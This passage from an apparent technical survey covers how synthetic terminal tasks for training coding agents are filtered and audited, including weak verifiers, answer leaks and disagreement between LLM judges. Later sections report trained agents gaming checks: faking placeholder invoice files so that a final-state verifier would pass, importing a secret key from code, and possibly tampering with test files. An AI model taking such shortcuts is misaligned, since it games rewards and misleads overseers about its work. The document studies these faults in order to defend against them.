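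This 40% is neither a rejection rate, because the tasks stay in the collection, nor a defect rate, because a small model fails many sound tasks. Ivison and colleagues also tested a larger model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, giving it eight attempts at each of 250 tasks from several collections. They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

| Collection | Type of task | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Unsolved after eight |
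|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tmax | Generated terminal tasks | 49% | 57% | 60% | 40% |
| Endless Terminals | Generated terminal tasks, filtered with o3 | 92% | 94% | 95% | 5% |
| TermiGen | Generated terminal tasks | 57% | 64% | 66% | 34% |
| TerminalTraj | Tasks built from repositories | 54% | 63% | 65% | 35% |
| CLI-Gym | Repair of environments that a model has broken | 41% | 52% | 55% | 45% |
| SWE-Smith | Bugs inserted into real software | 54% | 69% | 72% | 28% |

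The gap between 95% for *Endless Terminals* and 60% for Tmax is partly a result of filtering, because *Endless Terminals* excludes every task that o3 failed sixteen times. If the discarded half had been kept and Gemini 3 Flash had failed all of it, its pass@8 would be about 48%, lower than for Tmax. It would probably solve some of those tasks, which would put the figure above 48%. The published numbers therefore don't show that the *Endless Terminals* generator writes solvable tasks more often. Its tasks do seem easier, however, because o3 and Gemini 3 Flash solve so many of the remaining ones on every attempt.

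The share of Tmax tasks solved rises only from 57% to 60% between four and eight attempts. If every task still unsolved after four attempts had a 5% chance of success on each further attempt, four more should have solved about another 8% of the collection, not 3%. Ivison and colleagues take the persistently low pass rate as a sign of real difficulty rather than luck in individual attempts. The small increase rules out luck as the main cause, but it would also occur if many tasks were unsolvable, and Ivison and colleagues acknowledge that some may be infeasible.

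The other collections offer some evidence that many unsolved tasks are sound. According to Ivison and colleagues, TermiGen and TerminalTraj validated their tasks with solutions from a stronger teacher model, yet Gemini 3 Flash failed all eight attempts on about a third of the tasks in each. If the earlier validation was reliable, most of these failures come from the solver or its harness. But such validation can accept faulty tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how many of Tmax's unsolved tasks are defective.

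The two 40% figures for Tmax, one from a small model with 32 attempts and the other from a larger model with eight, don't show that both models failed the same tasks. The second figure also has a sampling error of about six points in either direction. If the failures did overlap, that would point towards defects, because models of different ability should differ more on tasks that are merely hard. A list of the tasks that both models failed would be more useful than either total, and auditing it would take much less work than auditing the whole collection.

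### How solver attempts favor weak verifiers

A filter that requires at least one successful solver attempt keeps tasks with lax tests more often than properly tested tasks of the same difficulty, because lax tests are easier to pass.

Suppose a share w of the candidates have weak verifiers, which a solver passes with probability q per attempt, and the rest are sound tasks, which it passes with probability p. After a filter that requires at least one success in k attempts, the share with weak verifiers is

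w[1 − (1 − q)^k] / {w[1 − (1 − q)^k] + (1 − w)[1 − (1 − p)^k]}.

This example uses hypothetical figures, not data from a real pipeline. In this example, 30% of candidates have weak verifiers, and a solver passes those candidates 60% of the time and sound tasks 10% of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Share of all candidates kept | Share of sound tasks discarded | Weak share of the kept tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
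| 1 | 25% | 90% | 72% |
| 2 | 39% | 81% | 65% |
| 4 | 53% | 66% | 55% |
| 8 | 70% | 43% | 43% |
| 16 | 87% | 19% | 34% |

With two attempts, the filter raises the share of weak tasks from 30% to about 65%. It also rejects 61% of the candidates, which could easily be mistaken for strict quality control. With sixteen attempts, the weak share is about 34%, because most of the sound tasks also pass.

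The size of the effect depends on how much the lax tests help. If a stronger solver passed 90% of the weak tasks and 50% of the sound ones, weak tasks would make up 36% of those kept after two attempts. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 two attempts, so their results may be closer to this case than to the one in the table. They also had a judge look for weak verifiers, a check that builders relying on solver attempts alone don't have.

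In this model, more attempts bring the weak share back towards 30% but never below it. If the pool also contains unsolvable tasks, filtering raises the weak share even with a perfect solver and unlimited attempts, because it removes the impossible tasks and keeps the weakly tested ones. *Endless Terminals* lost half of its candidates at this stage. If none of the discarded tasks had weak verifiers, the filter would have raised a 10% weak share to 20%. The remaining tasks would be better on the whole because the impossible ones are gone, but a larger share of them would reward a shortcut.

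Filtering with few solver attempts discards many hard but sound tasks and favors weakly tested ones. More attempts reduce both problems, but they require more compute and give the solver more chances to guess a requirement that the instruction omits.

### Reference solutions in a fresh sandbox

A reference solution can show that a task is solvable, however hard it would be for an agent. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses reference solutions to make tasks harder over fifteen rounds. In each round, as in *T1*, a model lengthens the reference solution of an existing task, then updates the other parts to match. The pipeline builds the new environment from its initial state, runs the solution and accepts the task only if the verifier passes. It also requires every condition in the tests to appear in the instruction or be discoverable in the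 container, which is meant to catch hidden requirements that a reference solution can't reveal.

The rounds produced 37,484 tasks. Between 74.5% and 81.5% of candidates passed validation in each round, with no clear trend. The share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could solve in four attempts fell from 90% in the first round to 2.5% in the last, so a filter that kept only the tasks it solved would have rejected 10% of the first round and 97.5% of the last. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also generated the tasks, so its failures can't simply mean that it was unable to produce a working solution. When it wrote a task, it could build on the previous solution, which it didn't have when it tried to solve the task.

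Li and colleagues also report 498 to 572 accepted tasks per 1,000 synthesis attempts. This yield is lower than the pass rate for candidates, presumably because some attempts never produce a candidate that reaches the sandbox. The first round produced 2,820 accepted tasks at a rate of 551.6 per 1,000 attempts, which implies 5,112 attempts, or exactly eight for each of the 639 starting tasks. The rejection rate for that round was therefore about 45% of attempts but only 22.5% of candidates.

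Hidden requirements could still explain part of the steep fall in the solver's success. From the first round to the last, the median number of conditions in the tests grew from 17 to 57, but the median instruction grew only from 85 to 122 words. Some of the added conditions may be hard to infer from the instruction, even if the consistency check accepts them.

Partial scores help test this explanation. An agent that failed only because of one hidden requirement should still meet most of the test conditions. In the first round, 86.4% of failed attempts met at least three-quarters of the conditions, so over-strict tests could plausibly account for some of those failures. In the last round, only 1.2% did, and failed attempts met 16% of the conditions on average. The last round's scores fit tasks that are hard throughout better than tasks with one unfair test, although a single missing path or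 setting early in a long task could make every later condition fail.

The order in which a model writes the parts of a task also affects how many candidates pass validation. In a small pilot over three rounds, Li and colleagues compared writing the solution first with writing the instruction first. When tasks built on earlier successes, 74.1% of candidates passed with the solution first and 55.0% with the instruction first. When every round started from the original tasks, the rates were 65.9% and 41.8%. Part of this gain may be less valuable than it looks, because tests written after a solution can overfit to it.

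Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, apply the same kind of check to smaller collections. Their pipeline estimates how often the model in training solves an existing task, chooses whether to make the task harder, easier or different, and has a language model rewrite it. The pipeline accepts a new task only if the task's reference solution earns a reward of 1 in an isolated environment. Difficulty guides the rewriting, but the pipeline doesn't discard a task for being hard.

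They compared this method with three fixed prompting recipes, running each until it had 100 accepted tasks. The results again show how much yield depends on what the builders count.

| Method | Records | Task directories | Attempts | Accepted per record | Accepted per directory | Accepted per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 121 | 210 | 226 | 83% | 48% | 44% |
| Self-Instruct | 113 | 194 | 190 | 88% | 52% | 53% |
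| Evol-Instruct | 112 | 195 | 207 | 89% | 51% | 48% |
| Envs-FORGE | 120 | 203 | 291 | 83% | 49% | 34% |

All four methods reject about half of their task directories. *Envs-FORGE* has clearly the lowest yield, at 1 task for every 2.91 attempts, but its attempts are also the shortest. Self-Instruct has slightly more directories than attempts, so each directory can't be the output of a separate attempt, and it is unclear whether any of the three counts is the number of distinct candidates. Wu and colleagues say the reference check certifies only that a task is internally consistent.

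### Attempts with and without a hint

A builder can combine the two tests by giving one solver extra help. *CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao and colleagues, 2026) creates an internal hint for each task with the main steps and expected intermediate results. One agent attempts the task with the hint and another without it. The pipeline keeps the task only if the hinted attempt succeeds and the unhinted attempt fails. The task must also pass a fail-to-pass check, with the hinted solution as the reference. The whole pipeline, which also removes poor ideas, unclear specifications and broken containers, keeps 33.6% of candidates.

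The hinted success shows that the verifier can be satisfied, and the unhinted failure shows that the task isn't trivial. The 66.4% rejection rate therefore includes sound tasks that were too easy for the second agent, so it is a poor estimate of the defect rate. It is also hard to compare with the 50% in *Endless Terminals*, where the solver filter removes hard tasks rather than easy ones.

Requiring an unhinted attempt to fail makes the filter select against weak verifiers instead of for them. In the illustrative pool from before, 30% of candidates have weak verifiers. If the hinted agent does equally well on all tasks, and one unhinted attempt fails on 40% of the weak tasks and 90% of the sound ones, the weak share of the kept tasks falls from 30% to 16%.

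But the same rule favors tasks with hidden requirements. If the hint names the output folder and the instruction doesn't, the hinted agent passes and the unhinted one fails, so the pipeline keeps the task. Suppose 10% of candidates have a hidden requirement, and the unhinted agent solves half of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones. If the hinted agent does equally well on both kinds, faulty tasks rise from 10% of the candidates to about 18% of the tasks kept. Hints can make an unsolvable task look solvable but difficult when they supply a fact missing from the instruction, but not when they only suggest a method.

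*CLI-Universe* has some protection against this. Separate agents write the tests and the solution without seeing each other's work, so they are less likely to share an unstated assumption, though both depend on the same specification. Hua and colleagues also ran their test-writing procedure on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a human-made benchmark, and checked the new tests against the official solutions. The solutions passed on 91% of the sampled tasks. Most of the generated tests that failed the official solutions on the other 9% were probably wrong or too strict, since the benchmark accepts those solutions. This check is more informative than one against a reference solution from the same pipeline, because the people who wrote the official solutions had never seen the generated tests.

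### Several different solvers

Sixteen attempts by one model can all fail for the same reason. If o3 can't read a file format, its chance of solving a task that depends on the format may be zero, and the filter will discard the task however many attempts it allows. Using several different models as solvers reduces this risk. Suppose one model can never solve a task and two others each solve it in 30% of attempts. Sixteen attempts by the first model will all fail, but two attempts by each of the three models will all fail only 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time.

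Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, use such a mixture for tasks on simulated personal computers, which contain websites, online services and local files. They combine three openly available models with six harnesses, giving eighteen possible solvers, from which they draw six attempts per task, three of them with a hint. Any success is evidence that the task can be done, and the success rate is used to estimate its difficulty. In one published example, one of the three hinted attempts completed the task. Using several harnesses also makes it less likely that an incompatibility like the one in TerminalTraj will cause a valid task to be rejected.

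Using varied solvers doesn't remove the advantage of weak verifiers, since any of the six solvers might find the shortcut. The pipeline therefore compares the programmatic verifier with two other judges after every attempt. One is a language model that reads the record of the attempt, and the other is an agent that inspects the computer before and after. All three must agree on all six attempts, or the task goes back for revision. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of disagreement, only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of tasks would pass on the first try. A task that fails may have a faulty verifier or an unreliable judge.

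Wang and colleagues kept 341 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than the three used for filtering, solves only about 60% of them. If the tasks had been filtered with a single solver, a stronger model's 40% failure rate would be a reason to suspect that some of the original successes came from shortcuts or lucky guesses. Here three judges agreed, which makes shortcuts less likely, but a hint may have supplied information that GPT-6 Astra didn't receive. Rerunning it with the hints on the tasks it failed would help show which are hard and which have incomplete instructions, particularly if someone then checked what each hint added.

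## Weak tests and leaked answers

An agent can pass a task without doing it if the tests accept wrong work or the environment contains the answer. Both faults are harder to count than failed builds, because nothing crashes and the reward looks normal. Most published counts come from language models that read an environment's files and judge whether the tests are adequate. One such audit found faults in 92.3% of the tasks in the Tmax collection, mostly weak tests, but the builders discarded only 7.1%.

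### From vacuous to weak verifiers

A perfect verifier accepts exactly those final container states that fulfil the instruction. A verifier is weak if it accepts at least one state that does not. The extreme case is a vacuous verifier, which accepts the untouched container, before any of the work has been done. Less extreme verifiers might accept an empty file, invented numbers in the right format, or a result that is wrong in one unusual case.

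The fail-to-pass check confirms only that A excludes s₀ and includes the state the reference solution produces, so it catches vacuous verifiers but not those with milder weaknesses.

An invented version of the log-counting task shows how a plausible mistake can pass. The log has three lines recording failed logins by alice and one recording a failed login by bob. A fifth line also names bob and reads "message repeated 4 times", because the logging program shortens runs of identical entries. The correct counts are 3 for alice and 5 for bob, but an agent that counts the lines for each name gets 3 and 2.

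| Check | Untouched container | Reference solution (alice 3, bob 5) | Wrong output (alice 3, bob 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| failed.csv exists | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The columns are "user" and "count" | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The users are alice and bob | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Every count is a positive whole number | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Alice's count is 3 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |

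The environment passes the fail-to-pass check, and the agent earns the full reward despite missing three of bob's five failed logins. A sixth check, that bob's count is 5, would catch the mistake. If the instruction asks for a script that can process any log, even six checks are too few, because the agent could count the failed logins itself and write a script that only prints the result. The verifier would have to run the script on a log that the agent hasn't seen.

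Two of the five verifier types that Ivison and colleagues use in Tmax take this approach. One runs the agent's program and a reference program on random inputs and requires identical outputs. The other requires a security filter to block every file in a malicious set and leave every file in a harmless set intact, so a filter that blocks everything fails.

Even a slightly weak verifier can do a lot of damage on a hard task. Suppose an agent does a task correctly with probability c, and the verifier accepts all correct work and a share b of wrong work. The share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is then

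(1 − c)b / [c + (1 − c)b].

With b at 5%, about 5% of the rewarded attempts are wrong if the agent succeeds half the time, 31% if it succeeds one time in ten, and 83% if it succeeds one time in a hundred. The value of b depends on which mistakes the agent makes, and training tends to raise it by rewarding the mistakes that pass the tests.

Partial credit creates another problem for the fail-to-pass check. Yang and colleagues give an agent 0.05 points for each assertion, or separate test condition, that it satisfies. A verifier with ten assertions can fail overall on the untouched container even if four of them already pass, and an agent that did nothing would then earn 0.2. Some assertions should pass from the start, such as one confirming that the agent hasn't damaged auth.log. They do little harm on their own, because every careful attempt gets the same bonus. Assertions that take only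 trivial work to pass, such as creating an empty file, are riskier because they give some poor attempts more credit than others. Running each assertion separately on the untouched container would not find these, because they fail until that work is done.

### The Tmax audit

Ivison and colleagues generated the Tmax tasks with Gemini 3 Pro and had GPT 5.6 Sol assign one label to each of the 14,601 results. They then used the same model to repair tasks with any of three labels.

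| Label | Tasks | Share of all tasks | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier too weak | 11,160 | 76.4% | 10,990 | 170 |
| Answer leak | 1,592 | 10.9% | 1,018 | 574 |
| Clean | 1,125 | 7.7% | none needed | 0 |
| Instruction and verifier in conflict | 441 | 3.0% | 432 | 9 |
| Instruction and environment in conflict | 177 | 1.2% | 0 | 177 |
| Other fault | 83 | 0.6% | 0 | 83 |
| Ambiguous instruction | 23 | 0.2% | 0 | 23 |
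| Trivial task | 0 | 0.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14,601 | 100% | 12,440 | 1,036 |

The weak-verifier label applies when the verifier doesn't fully test the final state, so that a model could pass without finishing the task. This would include both the alice and bob verifier and one that checks only whether a file exists. The 76.4% is therefore the share of tasks in which the judge saw a significant gap in the tests, not the share that an agent can pass with no effort. Vacuous verifiers have no label of their own, so the audit gives no rate for them.

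More elaborate tests don't seem to have prevented the problem. Only one of the five verifier types compares the agent's output with a fixed text. If the pipeline used all five equally often, at least 70% of the other four types' verifiers must have been labeled weak for the total to reach 76.4%. Ivison and colleagues don't break the labels down by verifier type, so it's unclear whether random inputs or paired sets of files helped.

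Each task has only one label, so the 10.9% leak rate excludes any leaky task that the judge labelled as weak instead. If the judge was otherwise right, the share of leaky tasks may be higher. All these rates also depend on the judge, and a second audit of Tmax, by Yao and colleagues, gave a different result.

### From 92.3% faulty to 7.1% discarded

The two figures differ only because Ivison and colleagues repaired 12,440 tasks. They discarded all 283 tasks with labels they didn't try to repair. They also discarded 753 tasks with repairable labels, presumably because no usable repair resulted.

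Leaks were by far the hardest of the three faults to repair. GPT 5.6 Sol's repairs saved 98% of the tasks with weak verifiers but only 64% of those with leaks, so tasks with leaks make up more than half of the discards. Ivison and colleagues don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that making a test stricter doesn't change the container, but removing a leak usually does, and the task may need the file that contains the answer.

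The repair counts show how many tasks GPT 5.6 Sol changed. Some of those tasks may still be faulty, because the judge may not have classified the repaired versions again. Repaired tasks make up 91.7% of the 13,565 in the finished collection, so its quality depends mostly on repairs whose success rate is unknown. GPT 5.6 Sol had also diagnosed the faults it was repairing.

A model told that a verifier is too weak may overcorrect by adding a check that rejects correct work or enforces a requirement missing from the instruction. Running a reference solution against the new tests would reveal some of these errors, but Ivison and colleagues don't list one among the parts of a Tmax task. They would have trouble noticing a repair that made a task unsolvable, because their 9-billion-parameter model never succeeds on roughly 40% of tasks.

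The unrepaired version of Tmax also appears to be in use. Yang and colleagues trained on 14,601 Tmax tasks, the number in the collection before repair. Results reported for "Tmax" can therefore come from collections with very different tests, and the number of tasks is the easiest way to tell them apart.

### The T1 audit

For *T1*, Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to audit tasks that had already passed a stricter mechanical check, in which a reference solution had to satisfy the task's verifier in a fresh sandbox. The model accepted 5,902 tasks (39.3%), rated 3,251 borderline (21.7%) and rejected 5,847 (39.0%).

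These percentages don't give a rate for weak verifiers, because Yang and colleagues don't count the reasons for rejection separately. Test coverage makes up 10% of the auditor's weighted score, and agreement between the instruction and the verifier makes up 20%. A task could therefore lose every point for coverage and still score 90%. Minimum scores and the rule that rejects inadequate verifiers outright are meant to keep such a task from passing.

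Yang and colleagues report no counts from the second audit, which followed the repair of 6,875 tasks, so the success rate of the repairs is unknown. The finished collection has 15,000 tasks, which equals the sum of the task counts for the three verdicts in the first audit.

This match has at least two possible explanations. The builders may have chosen 15,000 tasks before the audit and kept them all. If so, at least 2,223 tasks entered the collection without passing the first audit or being repaired, since that audit accepted only 5,902 and the builders repaired 6,875. These could all be borderline tasks that the builders considered good enough. Alternatively, the builders may have audited more tasks and published the verdicts only for the 15,000 they kept.

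The second explanation fits better with their description of the collection as the part of a larger pool that passed the audit. That pool appears to be the 37,484 tasks of Li and colleagues, and the collection's 15,000 tasks are 40% of it. The rejection rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 60%, depending on when and why the builders left out the other 22,484 tasks.

The repairs changed only the instructions, so they couldn't remove a leaked file or add a missing test, but they could make a weak verifier adequate by narrowing the task. If the log-counting instruction required only alice's count, the five checks above would be nearly sufficient, but the task would no longer teach the agent to handle compressed log entries. Yang and colleagues don't say whether any of their repairs narrowed a task this way.

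### Checks that go beyond reading

A judge that reads a verifier has to predict which outputs would pass, so some builders look for more direct evidence. In *CLI-Universe*, for example, the official solutions to Terminal-Bench 2 passed the generated tests on 91% of the sampled tasks. The sample had at most 89 tasks, so the margin of error is about six points.

The 91% measures how often the generated tests accept correct work. It doesn't measure whether they reject wrong work, since a verifier that accepted everything would score 100%. In a second comparison, which is more relevant to weakness, an agent running GPT-5.4 compared the meaning of the generated and official tests and found an 88% match. Tests that left out a major requirement should not match, but a language model could easily overlook a gap as small as the missing check on bob's count.

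Failed attempts at Terminal-Bench 2 would make a better check. The official tests reject these attempts, so builders could run the generated tests on the same final states and measure the share that pass. This would estimate how often the generated tests accept incorrect work, at least for mistakes that agents actually make.

Peng and colleagues have a model consider the deliberately wrong outputs of an imagined lazy student while it writes the tests. They don't report how many checks the model tightened as a result, so the benefit is hard to judge.

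The result depends on which wrong outputs the model proposes. In the alice and bob example, a dummy file that gives each user a count of 1 fails the fifth check, so the verifier looks sound. Only someone who thought of the compressed log entry would try counts of 3 and 2. The method also doesn't require the model to run the wrong outputs, so it has to predict whether they would pass. Running them would remove that source of error with little extra work, because the pipeline needs a working container anyway. *Arctic-SWE* does this for software-repair tasks by running wrong patches against the tests.

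Another approach is to tell an agent to earn the reward without doing the work, and to drop any task on which it succeeds by cheating. Such a success is strong evidence of a weak verifier because the shortcut worked against the real one. Someone still has to separate cheating from honest solutions, or the filter will discard sound tasks that the agent solved properly.

The result also depends on whether the agent can see the tests. If it can, it can copy the expected counts into failed.csv, and almost any task with a fixed answer will look defective. If it can't, it may miss shortcuts that an agent in training would eventually find by trial and error.

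Training gives rare shortcuts many more chances to appear than a brief adversarial test does. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports over 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning for an open-weight coding and reasoning model. If a run of that size covered 100,000 tasks, each would receive about 1,000 attempts. A shortcut that an agent finds once in 1,000 attempts would then have a 63% chance of appearing during training, but only a 2% chance of appearing in twenty adversarial attempts. The main reason to test with an agent that is trying to cheat is that it should find shortcuts more often than this.

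Yang and colleagues run the verifier inside the container that the agent controls, and they acknowledge that nothing detects tampering while a task is running. An agent might therefore pass even thorough tests by altering a file or program they rely on. Yang and colleagues suggest making the test files read-only and comparing them with a stored checksum before scoring. Auditors who only read the tests could miss this problem, because it comes from how the pipeline runs them.

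Trained agents do attempt this kind of deception, though not always successfully. In a light check of their 9-billion-parameter model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Ivison and colleagues found one attempt where the agent accidentally deleted the invoices it was supposed to process. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand, reasoning that the verifier probably checked only the final state. The attempt scored 0, but a verifier that checked only the filenames and the format of the results would have rewarded it.

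### Leaks in the instruction and leaks in files

An instruction leaks if it gives away the answer or the tests. In the log-counting task, it might include the fact that bob failed five times, or list the exact conditions that the tests check. Files can leak in more ways. The container might hold a copy of the tests, the finished failed.csv, or the script that generated the log, with each user's failure count at the top. In a debugging task, a comment next to the faulty line might explain the bug.

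Leaks in the instruction are easier to find because the text is short, but harder to define. Peng and colleagues require every instruction to give exact file paths and output formats, so that the tests don't check for anything the agent couldn't know. They also forbid solution hints, implementation strategies and test cases. An instruction needs enough detail to avoid hidden requirements without showing the agent what to fake. Yang and colleagues' repairs risk giving away too much whenever they add a missing requirement to an instruction, which is a good reason to audit the tasks again.

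Few builders publish a count of leaks. Of the five pipelines in the table, only Tmax has a separate one.

| Builders | Leaks in the instruction | Leaks in files | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | No separate label | Judge looks for answers or tests in the initial container | 1,592 of 14,601 tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | Judge rejects leaked tests, with no location specified | Same rule | Included in 5,847 rejections |
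| Peng and colleagues | Prompt forbids hints and test cases | Prompt asks for installed software that doesn't make the task trivial | None |
| *CLI-Universe* | Pipeline drops tasks that an agent solves without the hint | Same rule | None for leaks alone |
| *Meta-Task* | Judge removes successful attempts that benefited from a leak | Same rule, including revealing comments in code | Included in 1,783 attempts removed |

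*CLI-Universe* keeps a task only if an agent without the hint fails it. This rule should also remove many tasks with leaked answers, though that isn't its purpose, because a leaked answer makes failure less likely. However, the agent makes only one attempt and may not notice the file with the answer.

In *Meta-Task*, Pan, He and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks in the records of attempts rather than in the task files. They generated about 15,000 tasks and had a model make 14,040 attempts, of which 5,004 passed. A judge then read the successful attempts and removed 1,783 (35.6%). In some of these, a leaked solution or a revealing comment had made the task easier, and others were too short to be useful for training. There are no separate counts for these reasons, so 35.6% is only an upper limit on the share removed for leaks.

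The 35.6% is also a share of successful attempts, not of tasks. A leak makes success more likely, so leaky tasks should be more common among the successes than in the whole collection. So the 35.6% doesn't show that leaks are more common in these tasks than in Tmax, where the rate is 10.9%.

Pan and colleagues chose this method because they think judges that read code without seeing it run are unreliable, both raising false alarms and missing real problems. They publish no error rates for either method, but their argument applies directly to the Tmax audit, in which the judge classified tasks without a record of any attempt.

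Reading an agent's attempts reveals a leak only if the agent used it. This matters little to Pan and colleagues, who train a model to imitate the remaining attempts and can ignore leaks that don't appear in them. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where the agent attempts the same task many times and may later find a leak it missed at first.

An agent that can read the answer doesn't always earn the reward. In another Terminal-Bench 2.0 attempt that Ivison and colleagues examined, the agent was supposed to recover a secret key by attacking a cipher, but it imported the key from the cipher's code. This attempt also scored 0. A judge given only the container might well have labelled the task leaky, although this use of the leak failed. *Veritas* runs a suspected shortcut against the real verifier before reporting a defect, which would help separate leaks that earn a reward from those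 that don't.

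## How far auditors agree on what is defective

Two groups have used language models to audit the Tmax collection. In August 2026, Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4 had labeled 64.2% of the tasks defective. Ivison and colleagues, who built the collection, later used GPT 5.6 Sol, which labeled 92.3% defective. The tasks were almost the same, so the 28-point gap comes mainly from the judges and their instructions. Because defect rates from LLM judges depend partly on the judge, they are more useful for comparing collections labeled by the same judge than for estimating how many environments are faulty.

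### One judge and three collections

GPT-5.4 judged each task from its files alone and gave it one of eight labels. Ivison and colleagues adopted the same labels but published shorter definitions.

| Verdict | Rubric of Yao and colleagues | Definition of Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | A correct solution passes, and the tests recompute the true answer or compare the output with a correct stored one | No issues found |
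| Verifier too weak | Made-up output in a plausible form would pass, for instance because the tests check only the format or only fixed inputs | The tests don't fully cover the final state, so an agent can pass without finishing |
| Instruction and verifier in conflict | A solution that follows the instruction fails | The two contradict each other |
| Instruction and environment in conflict | The container lacks files, programs or services that the task needs | The two contradict each other |
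| Answer leak | The instruction or a file in the container gives away the answer | The initial container holds the answer or the tests |
| Ambiguous instruction | Two reasonable readings lead to different outputs, and the tests accept only one | The instruction is ambiguous |
| Trivial task | The work is too easy to teach anything, such as copying a file | The task is trivial |
| Other | Any other real defect, such as tests that crash | Any other issue |

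Yao and colleagues applied their rubric to three collections.

| Collection | Clean | Verifier too weak | All other faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tmax | 35.8% | 40.4% | 23.8% |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 51.4% | 38.5% |
| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 67.2% | 29.5% |

One judge used the same rubric for all three rows, so differences in strictness can't explain why Tmax ranks first. Only TermiGen and TerminalTraj validated their tasks with a stronger model's solutions. That step rarely reveals weak tests, the most common fault in all three collections, so Tmax could rank first without it. TermiGen also used its environments to collect demonstrations for another model to imitate, and lax tests do less damage there than in reinforcement learning.

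The ranking could still be partly wrong if GPT-5.4 judges some kinds of task more harshly than others. For example, TerminalTraj's tasks come from existing repositories, and their tests may be harder to assess for a judge that can't run the code.

### The two audits of Tmax

Yao and colleagues audited 14,399 Tmax tasks, and Ivison and colleagues audited 14,601. The difference of 202 tasks is too small to matter. If GPT-5.4 had also judged all 202 defective, the share of tasks it judged clean would have fallen only from 35.8% to 35.3%.

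The instructions may have mattered more. Yao and colleagues call a verifier too weak if fabricated output would pass. Ivison and colleagues call it too weak if the tests leave part of the final state unchecked, so a verifier is more likely to count as too weak under their definition.

One Tmax task shows how auditors can disagree about whether a verifier is defective. The agent has to write a log archiver in C that watches a folder for new files, passes them to a filter script through a specified function and updates its records in a specified way. The tests check that a process called "archiver" is running, that the output files exist and that the totals are right before and after a new file arrives, so a working archiver in Python would pass. GPT-5.4 judged this verifier too weak because the tests ignore several explicit requirements. Another auditor could reasonably accept it, because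 an agent would still have to build something that processes logs correctly, and invented totals would probably fail once the new file arrived.

The short definitions may only summarize a longer prompt, so GPT 5.6 Sol may not have used a looser standard. It is also a newer and stronger model, so it may have found real gaps that GPT-5.4 missed, but it could also raise more far-fetched objections to sound tests. Running GPT 5.6 Sol on a few hundred tasks with the full rubric of Yao and colleagues would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

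The two models also used the labels differently. The share of tasks labeled as having weak verifiers was 36 percentage points higher in the later audit, but the clean share was only 28 points lower, so the combined share of the other fault labels fell by about eight points. GPT-5.4 labeled at least 15 Tmax tasks trivial (Yao and colleagues drew 15 of them for a later check), while GPT 5.6 Sol labeled none trivial.

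The totals alone limit how well the two audits can agree on individual tasks. GPT-5.4 called about 5,150 tasks clean and GPT 5.6 Sol 1,125, so at least 4,000 tasks must have received opposite verdicts. The models therefore agreed on at most 72% of tasks. Two judges that handed out "clean" and "defective" at random, at the same rates, would agree on 62%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

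κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the two Tmax audits, kappa is at most (0.72 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.26, which is low.

Neither total shows which judge is closer to the truth. If d is the true defect rate, s the share of defective tasks that a judge flags and f the share of sound tasks that it wrongly flags, the judge will report a defect rate of

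ds + (1 − d)f.

Suppose that 75% of the tasks are defective. GPT-5.4 would produce its published figure of 64% if it flagged 80% of the defective tasks and 17% of the sound ones. GPT 5.6 Sol would produce its figure of 92% if it flagged 98% of the defective tasks and 75% of the sound ones. Both published figures would then be wrong. But if 92% of the tasks are defective, GPT 5.6 Sol could be almost perfect and GPT-5.4 could be missing about three in ten defective tasks.

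The easiest way to narrow this down would be to test a random sample of the 4,000 or more disputed tasks. By trying to pass 100 of them with deliberately wrong solutions, a person could estimate the share with weak tests to within about ten percentage points.

Ivison and colleagues also had more reason than Yao and colleagues to prefer a strict judge. They repaired most of the faulted tasks, so a false positive usually led only to an unnecessary rewrite, and flagging too many tasks was safer than flagging too few. Yao and colleagues discarded every task that GPT-5.4 faulted, so each false positive removed a sound task.

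### A blind check with Claude Opus 4.8

Yao and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's verdicts with a model from another developer. They drew 15 Tmax environments from each of the eight verdict categories, removed the labels, shuffled the 120 environments and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge each one from its files.

| | Claude Opus 4.8: clean | Claude Opus 4.8: defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4: clean | 6 | 9 | 15 |
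| GPT-5.4: defective | 11 | 94 | 105 |

The models agreed on whether an environment was defective in 100 of the 120 cases (83.3%), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.28. The sample contains so few clean environments that labeling every environment defective would have matched GPT-5.4's judgment in 105 cases (87.5%).

Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed 94 of GPT-5.4's 105 defective verdicts (89.5%) but only 6 of its 15 clean ones (40%). Yao and colleagues conclude that their reported shares of clean environments may be too high and that a "defective" label deserves more trust than a "clean" one. The clean label still carries some information, since Claude Opus 4.8 was about four times as likely to call an environment clean if GPT-5.4 had called it clean rather than defective.

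GPT-5.4 also attempted the roughly 5,150 tasks it had called clean and solved about 3,500 of them at least once in two tries. This result doesn't establish whether the tasks' tests are strict enough.

The two models agreed on the exact verdict in 27 of 120 cases (22.5%). Chance alone would give 12.5%, because GPT-5.4's verdicts were spread equally over eight labels, and kappa is 0.11. Agreement is low partly because each environment gets one label even if it has several faults. In one task, the agent is supposed to recover a matrix of numbers from a voice memo and write a program that applies it. The container also holds the tests' reference program, and an agent read the matrix from its code. The published verdict is "trivial task", but the environment also fits the definition of an answer leak.

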